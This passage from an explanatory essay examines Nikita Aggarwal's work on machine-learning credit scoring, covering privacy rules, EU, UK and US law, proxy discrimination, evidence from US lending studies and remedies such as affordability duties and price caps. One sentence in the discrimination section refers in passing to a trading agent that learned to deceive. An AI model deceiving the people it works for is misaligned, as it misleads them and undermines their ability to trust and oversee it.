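The researchers still estimated that consumers as a whole were slightly better off, by 0.23 to 0.60 per cent, because consumers put a high value on privacy. That average includes people who got no loan, who may also find it harder to get credit later. The researchers estimated that a first loan of this kind raises a borrower's chance of getting formal credit over the next four years by 13.7 percentage points.

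The study doesn't isolate the effect of losing predictive data, because the change also stopped the lender from pressing borrowers for repayment by contacting their friends and relatives. A ban on reading social media posts might therefore reduce lending by less than this change did. Even so, the results support both Aggarwal's warning about whom a ban would hurt and her earlier view that it could do more good than harm.

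### From limiting data to limiting its uses

Aggarwal's view of that harm has changed. In 2021, she considered the argument that borrowers may gain more autonomy from a loan than they lose by giving up control of their data. She replied that some borrowers gained immediately, but the spread of surveillance would harm everyone in the long run.

Aggarwal was less sure a year later, in *Fintech and the Evolving Regulation of Consumer Financial Privacy* (2022). She distinguished the intrinsic value of privacy (control over one's data for its own sake) from its instrumental value in preventing harms such as exploitation. She thought individual control was becoming "increasingly unworkable" as lenders processed more data with AI, and that some borrowers might even benefit from less control if that got them cheaper credit. She left open how much control was worth for its own sake.

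In *Locating Consumer Financial Regulation* (2025), Aggarwal argues that the benefits of data to some consumers can outweigh both the intrinsic harm of collecting it and the harm to other consumers, such as higher prices. She now wants regulators to let data flow securely and to focus on how firms use it. They would do this through rules on financial products, firms' treatment of customers and firms' financial safety. She warns regulators against relying too heavily on consent, data minimisation or fixed limits on the flow of data.

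Suppose a lender can tell from a customer's bank records that she runs out of money before each payday. A limit on the flow of data would keep those records from the lender. A limit on use would let the lender use them to check whether she can afford a loan, but forbid it from sending her an expensive offer the day before she is paid.

This revises the claim that data protection is consumer protection. Aggarwal still thinks financial regulators should protect people from harmful uses of their data, and she has distrusted consent throughout. But she no longer thinks the traditional tools of data protection law are the best way to protect them, or gives privacy priority over access to credit.

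The change is smaller than it first appears. The 2025 article is about the United States, so it doesn't directly recommend that the UK weaken its own law. And a ban on using fitness data to score borrowers arguably already limits use rather than collection, since other firms could still collect the data for other purposes.

Her newer approach would preserve more of the benefits for thin-file borrowers, but it would be harder to enforce. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a lender holds social media data, but it must examine the lender's models and marketing to find out whether an offer was timed to exploit someone. The approach also does little to address her earlier worry that people will behave differently if they know lenders are watching.

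Aggarwal wrote the 2025 article partly in response to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 rule on sharing financial data. According to the Southwest Public Policy Institute, which opposes the rule, a federal court froze its deadlines in 2025 and the bureau is revisiting it.

### The law in late 2026

The EU has adopted something close to the ban she proposed in 2021. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires lenders to base creditworthiness assessments on information about the borrower's finances that is "necessary and proportionate". It bars them from using social networks as a source, or sensitive data such as health records. These rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

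The directive also limits what lenders do with their conclusions, as Aggarwal recommended in 2025. They may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the terms of the loan. But the ban on using social networks as a source applies to that assessment, so it doesn't by itself stop lenders from using them to choose whom to advertise to. Like her accuracy test, the requirement that data be "necessary" doesn't specify how much the data must improve the assessment.

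The EU Court of Justice has strengthened borrowers' rights over automated decisions. In December 2023, it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Lenders therefore can't avoid the rules simply by having an employee approve decisions based on the score. In February 2025, the court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a firm used their data to reach a result, and that a complicated formula is not enough. These rulings make it easier to challenge a mistake, but they do little to solve the problems Aggarwal identified with relying on individuals to protect themselves.

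The EU's AI Act classes most systems used to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

The UK doesn't have to follow the directive or the AI Act, and its own law has moved in the other direction on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives firms more freedom to make such decisions, provided that they tell people about the decisions and let them ask for human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. The Act includes neither Aggarwal's accuracy test nor her ban on social media data.

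Such a ban might harm UK borrowers less than Aggarwal feared in 2021. In the thesis, she reports that lenders had already turned from social and behavioural data towards financial data, partly because Facebook restricted other companies' access and Open Banking made it easier for customers to share bank records. But bank records can be intimate too. A lender that sees payments to a clinic, a church or a dating site could learn much of what it might have learned from social media.

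## Discrimination and inequality: who gains from machine-learning credit

Aggarwal writes about three kinds of fairness in lending. The first is avoiding unlawful discrimination, for instance by race or sex. The second is charging a price that matches the borrower's true risk, which economists call actuarial fairness. The third is a credit market that reduces poverty and inequality. A lender may achieve one of these while making another worse.

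In her 2021 article, Aggarwal treats discrimination as one part of distributional fairness. In her thesis, she mostly leaves discrimination law aside and concentrates on poverty and inequality, measured by what people consume, earn and own. She starts from the view that the UK is already too unequal and asks whether better credit scoring would help, without defending any theory of the ideal distribution.

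### When an accurate price widens inequality

Suppose two people each borrow £1,000 for a year and their lender puts them in the same score band. One has a high salary and a 4 per cent chance of default, and the other has a low wage and a 12 per cent chance. Assume the band contains equal numbers of each, the lender loses the whole loan in a default, and it wants only to cover its losses. It must then charge everyone about £87 in interest. If it buys better data and can tell the two groups apart, it will charge the high earner about £42 and the low earner about £136.

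Each price now matches the borrower's risk, and the lender has ignored race and sex. But the poorer borrower pays £49 more and the richer one £45 less. At the old price, the high earner was subsidising the low earner, probably without either knowing. In *The New Morality of Debt*, a 2021 essay in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, Aggarwal mentions borrowers who lose this hidden subsidy.

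She expects the loss to be limited, because score bands already separate safe borrowers from risky ones. Most of the risk-sharing within a band is between risky borrowers and slightly riskier ones. Better data can also help poorer borrowers, since a low-paid worker who has never missed a rent payment may be a safer borrower than a banker who spends everything he earns.

Lenders can also use data to estimate how much a borrower is willing to pay. Aggarwal calls pricing on this basis price discrimination, as opposed to price differentiation, which reflects risk. If the lender knows that the low earner never compares offers, it might charge her £160 instead of £136. She may still be able to afford the loan, but the price no longer matches her risk. Aggarwal is undecided about whether competition will prevent this. Open Banking makes it easier for rival lenders to enter the market, but companies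 such as Apple and Amazon already hold a lot of data and can offer credit inside products people use every day.

### How a model discriminates without knowing anyone's race

A model can disadvantage particular groups even if the lender deletes race and sex from its data, because other facts can act as proxies for them. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants from a city-centre postcode belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 10 of 100 from a suburb. If a model with no data on ethnicity takes 20 points off every city-centre applicant, minority applicants lose an average of about 18 points and everyone else loses about 4.

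Deleting the postcode as well may achieve little if the model can infer similar information from shopping habits or social contacts. In the IMF essay, Aggarwal warns that social media data contains more proxies than ordinary financial records, and that proxies are hard to detect in some machine-learning models.

Bias often starts in the training data. In *The Norms of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, Aggarwal gives the example of a dataset in which the successful applicants are overwhelmingly white and male. A model trained to copy those approvals would copy the prejudice behind them. Most credit models predict repayment instead, so bias enters less directly. Such a model may have too few minority borrowers to learn from. Or past lenders may have charged those borrowers more, which made some default, and the model then treats people like them as risky.

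Her example in the IMF essay is the Apple Card, which drew complaints that women got lower credit limits than men. The example is weaker than it looked, because New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in March 2021, the month the essay appeared, that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

Aggarwal still thinks that automation can reduce face-to-face prejudice. A loan officer who turns away good customers because of their race costs the bank money, and a model built to maximise profit would accept them. She adds that a scoring model makes the basis of a decision explicit, so unfair treatment is easier to detect than in an officer's private judgement. That is true of a simple scorecard but much less so of a deep neural network. The benefit also depends on how far the model replaces the officer.

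### What discrimination law covers

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a lender discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It discriminates indirectly if a rule it applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the lender can't justify the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender that penalised the city-centre postcode would presumably argue that doing so made its predictions more accurate. It would then matter whether the lender could have predicted defaults nearly as well without the postcode.

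In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. Federal regulators long interpreted it to cover disparate impact, the rough equivalent of indirect discrimination. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact. On that reading, lenders would still be liable for deliberate discrimination, including using a proxy to exclude a group on purpose.

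That matters a great deal for machine learning, because a model can find a proxy that nobody chose. As with the trading agent that learned to deceive, there is harm that no person intended. Mortgage borrowers have another route, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

In a 2025 survey of 4,073 American adults, reported in Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance*, 75 per cent had at least some concern that financial firms' use of AI could be biased or unfair, and only 8 per cent thought current laws protected them adequately. The survey measured people's concerns, not how often lenders discriminate.

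Even a strong discrimination law would do little for the low earner whose price rose to £136. Low income isn't a protected characteristic in either country, although the American Act protects people whose income comes from public assistance. If low earners are disproportionately from an ethnic minority, they might have a claim of indirect discrimination, but the lender could reply that its price reflects real risk.

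### The evidence from American lending

Aggarwal draws on two studies of US mortgages and one of personal loans. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared interest rates among borrowers of equivalent risk whose mortgages were backed by government-sponsored enterprises, such as Fannie Mae, or insured by the Federal Housing Administration. This backing largely protects lenders from default, so they can't easily justify a higher rate as payment for risk. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, which cost them over $450 million a year.

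Online lenders' racial gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans backed by the government-sponsored enterprises. On federally insured loans, their gaps were smaller for mortgages issued between 2009 and 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. In the 2021 article, published before the final version of this study, Aggarwal reported that algorithmic scoring had eliminated discrimination in approvals and reduced it in prices. The study's published results on price are less encouraging. Bartlett and colleagues also point out that an algorithm could learn to charge more in areas where people tend not to shop around.

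In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used records of past US mortgages to simulate how switching from traditional to machine-learning models for predicting defaults would affect different groups. The machine-learning models were more accurate. According to a summary by the research group FinReg Lab, Fuster and colleagues found that approvals would probably rise in every group, but that average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. These borrowers were also less likely to gain from the new models.

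Proxies for race explain only part of this. Aggarwal reports that at most 30 per cent of the improvement in accuracy came from "triangulation", in which a model infers hidden characteristics from other data. Most of the improvement came from the model's flexibility. A flexible model might give a small deposit much more weight when the borrower's income is irregular. A regulator could therefore remove every proxy for race and still leave most of the new accuracy, and probably some of the unequal effects, in place.

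The most favourable results come from Upstart, an American lending platform that considers applicants' education and employment. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) compared its actual decisions with those of a "traditional model" used for regulatory reporting. Under the traditional model, rejection would have been 70 per cent more likely and people with low credit scores would have paid higher rates. The borrowers who gained most were "invisible primes", who have low scores and short credit histories but rarely default.

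In the later journal version of *Invisible Primes*, the researchers report that Upstart approves 15 to 30 per cent of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. They attribute the gains for invisible primes mainly to the alternative data, though more sophisticated modelling also helps in certain segments. The alternative data helps to explain why the results look better than those for mortgages. Fuster and colleagues mostly asked what a better model could do for people who already had mortgages, while Upstart had new information about people lenders knew little about. But the researchers compared Upstart with a model, and a bank might have made different decisions.

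Invisible primes aren't necessarily poor. Some are young, and a model that considers education may well favour graduates. Di Maggio and Yao (2019) found in *Fintech Borrowers* that people who borrowed from online lenders had higher incomes, lived in richer neighbourhoods and were younger on average.

Most of these studies also cover only who got a loan and at what rate, not whether the borrower could afford it. The Upstart researchers went further and found that lending to invisible primes improved their economic outcomes. In 2023, Aggarwal knew of no study that tested whether machine learning or alternative data improved assessments of affordability.

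Many studies compare racial groups, so Aggarwal sometimes has to infer from them how rich and poor people are affected. Race and wealth are linked. In 2022, the median White household in the US had about $285,000 in wealth and the median Black household had about $45,000, according to UConn Today's *UConn Law Professor Examines How AI Shapes the Racial Wealth Gap*. But lenders could close a racial gap in approvals by accepting more well-paid Black applicants, without helping poor applicants of any race.

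### What credit can do for people on low incomes

In the thesis, Aggarwal concludes that the promise of algorithmic credit scoring is "credible yet strictly bounded". It is credible because lenders can identify some good borrowers whom they used to refuse. It is bounded partly because borrowing doesn't in itself make people richer. An affordable loan lets someone replace a broken boiler now and pay over several months, which economists call consumption smoothing. A loan can also raise her income if she invests the money well, but small, short-term loans rarely fund such investments, and people on low incomes need most of their money for essentials.

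The same technology can also do harm. Lenders may use it to sell unaffordable loans, which leave poor borrowers with less money than before. They may also use it to offer cheaper credit to people who are already well off and more likely to have money left over to invest. Inequality could then grow even if every loan were affordable.

Aggarwal illustrates this with three imaginary borrowers who have little or no credit history:

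| Borrower | High-street bank | Online lender, favourable data | Online lender, unfavourable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacinda, investment analyst on £100,000 | Card at 30% APR, £1,000 limit | Card at 25% APR, £1,500 limit | Lower limit and higher rate |
| Volodymyr, recent immigrant on £15,000 plus gig work | Refusal | Card at 30% APR, £500 limit | Refusal |
| Boris, unemployed with a criminal record | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

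Jacinda has just started work and has only ever used a debit card. The online lender sees her rent payments and bank records and offers her better terms. If she owed £1,000 for a year, the lower rate would save her about £50. But if her records showed rent arrears and a lot of expensive dinners, the extra data would cost her money.

Volodymyr has more at stake, because he otherwise borrows from payday lenders and sometimes from loan sharks. UK rules let payday lenders charge up to 0.8 per cent a day, so borrowing £500 for 30 days could cost him £120. The same borrowing would cost about £11 on the new card. But if his records look bad, the online lender also refuses him and he goes back to the payday lenders. The refusal might reflect his true risk, but it would still leave a poor man paying more for credit.

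Boris can't live on his benefits and has no income to repay a loan. He borrows from a loan shark, who threatens him when the debt grows. No scoring method would help him, because the lenders who refuse him are right that he can't repay.

Jacinda's case also shows a weakness in using inequality as the measure. Aggarwal says that raising the cost of credit for people like her could have a positive distributional effect. That is true in a narrow sense, because the gap between her and Volodymyr would shrink. But Volodymyr would be no better off, and the extra interest would go to the lender. It seems more sensible to judge the new methods mainly by how they affect Volodymyr.

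### Why wider access may not last

Some lenders widen access at first and later concentrate on the safest borrowers. Aggarwal cites research by Freedman and Jin on Prosper, an American platform where individuals lend to one another. Over time, Prosper excluded its riskiest borrowers and moved towards customers whom banks already served. In the UK, the online lender Zopa tightened its criteria after the pandemic began. A lender that can identify borrowers like Jacinda has reason to prefer them, especially when money becomes expensive.

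She admits that interest rates and regulation may explain this better than technology does. Some lenders may also have made unprofitable loans early on to win market share, although the Upstart researchers found that loans to people with poor traditional scores were no less profitable. The evidence for the pattern is suggestive, and the British evidence is largely anecdotal.

Aggarwal makes this pattern part of a larger theory she calls the technology-credit cycle. New scoring technology lets lenders make more loans more quickly. Excitement about the technology encourages them to take bigger risks and makes regulators reluctant to intervene. Lending grows until many borrowers can't repay, and then lenders cut back, which usually hurts people with low incomes most. The boom also funds the next round of technology.

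Aggarwal sees the growth in household debt before 2008 as one such boom. After the crash, banks refused more of their riskier customers, and low interest rates helped online lenders that used new scoring methods lend to them. The account is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the boom came from scoring and how much from low interest rates and weak rules. She leaves that question to future research.

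### Remedies

Her first remedy is a stricter affordability duty. When she wrote the thesis, the FCA required lenders to assess whether a consumer could afford a loan but, except for mortgages, didn't explicitly require them to refuse a loan that failed the assessment. Aggarwal suggests making lenders show that a loan is very likely to be affordable, even if the borrower's circumstances get worse. The existing rules have had some effect. BrightHouse, which sold household goods on credit, agreed to pay £14.8 million to about 249,000 customers after failings that included poor affordability checks, and it later became insolvent.

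Even with a strict test, lenders can't foresee a lost job or an illness, and a test that is too strict will exclude people who would have managed to repay. Aggarwal therefore suggests adding lower price caps, on which the evidence is mixed. Zinman found that a cap in Oregon pushed payday borrowers towards alternatives that were probably worse, whereas Melzer found that access to payday loans increased financial distress. The FCA's analysis suggested that few borrowers would switch to other kinds of credit under a cap of 0.8 per cent a day, but that more would switch under a lower one.

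Aggarwal prefers these rules to limits on data when the aim is to help poorer borrowers. She argues that blocking the bank records a lender might use to exploit Volodymyr would also block the ones that help him, and she made much the same argument again in 2025.

Hiding some information can still help borrowers. Services such as Experian Boost let people add good payment records to their files without adding bad ones, which preserves some of the old sharing of risk. Jansen and colleagues found that hiding past bankruptcies left consumers better off overall, at lenders' expense. But lenders may respond to hidden information by refusing whole groups. Turner and colleagues also found that adding data improved poorer borrowers' access to credit more than deleting it did.

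Affordability rules and price caps can stop bad loans, but they don't make affordable credit more available. Aggarwal therefore wants to expand non-profit lending and supports requiring commercial lenders to offer affordable credit to people on low incomes. Other customers would pay for this through higher prices, or the lenders' owners through lower profits. She argues that banks owe the public something in return for state-backed deposit insurance and access to central bank money. She also argues that many poor borrowers can't easily change whatever makes them look risky, and that the case for this requirement is stronger when the state does little to redistribute income.

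In the example of the two £1,000 loans, a lender that had to go back to charging everyone £87 could lose its high earners to a competitor that charged them £42, so the duty would have to cover every lender that might take them. But the argument from deposit insurance applies mainly to banks, and many of the companies that pioneered the new scoring methods weren't banks. Aggarwal replies that other financial firms often have an implicit state guarantee, but that is hard to believe of a small online lender.

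A more general objection, which she associates with the legal economists Kaplow and Shavell, is that governments can redistribute more efficiently through taxes and benefits than by changing the terms of contracts. Taxes can also spread the cost across everyone who can afford to pay, while a lending duty puts it on a particular company's owners and customers, some of whom may be poor themselves. Her answer is essentially that governments aren't redistributing enough. That makes subsidised lending a reasonable second choice for people like Volodymyr, who can repay a cheap loan but not an expensive one.

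It wouldn't help Boris, who couldn't repay even an interest-free loan. For people in his position, Aggarwal recommends better benefits, more help claiming them, and investment in skills and more secure, better-paid work.
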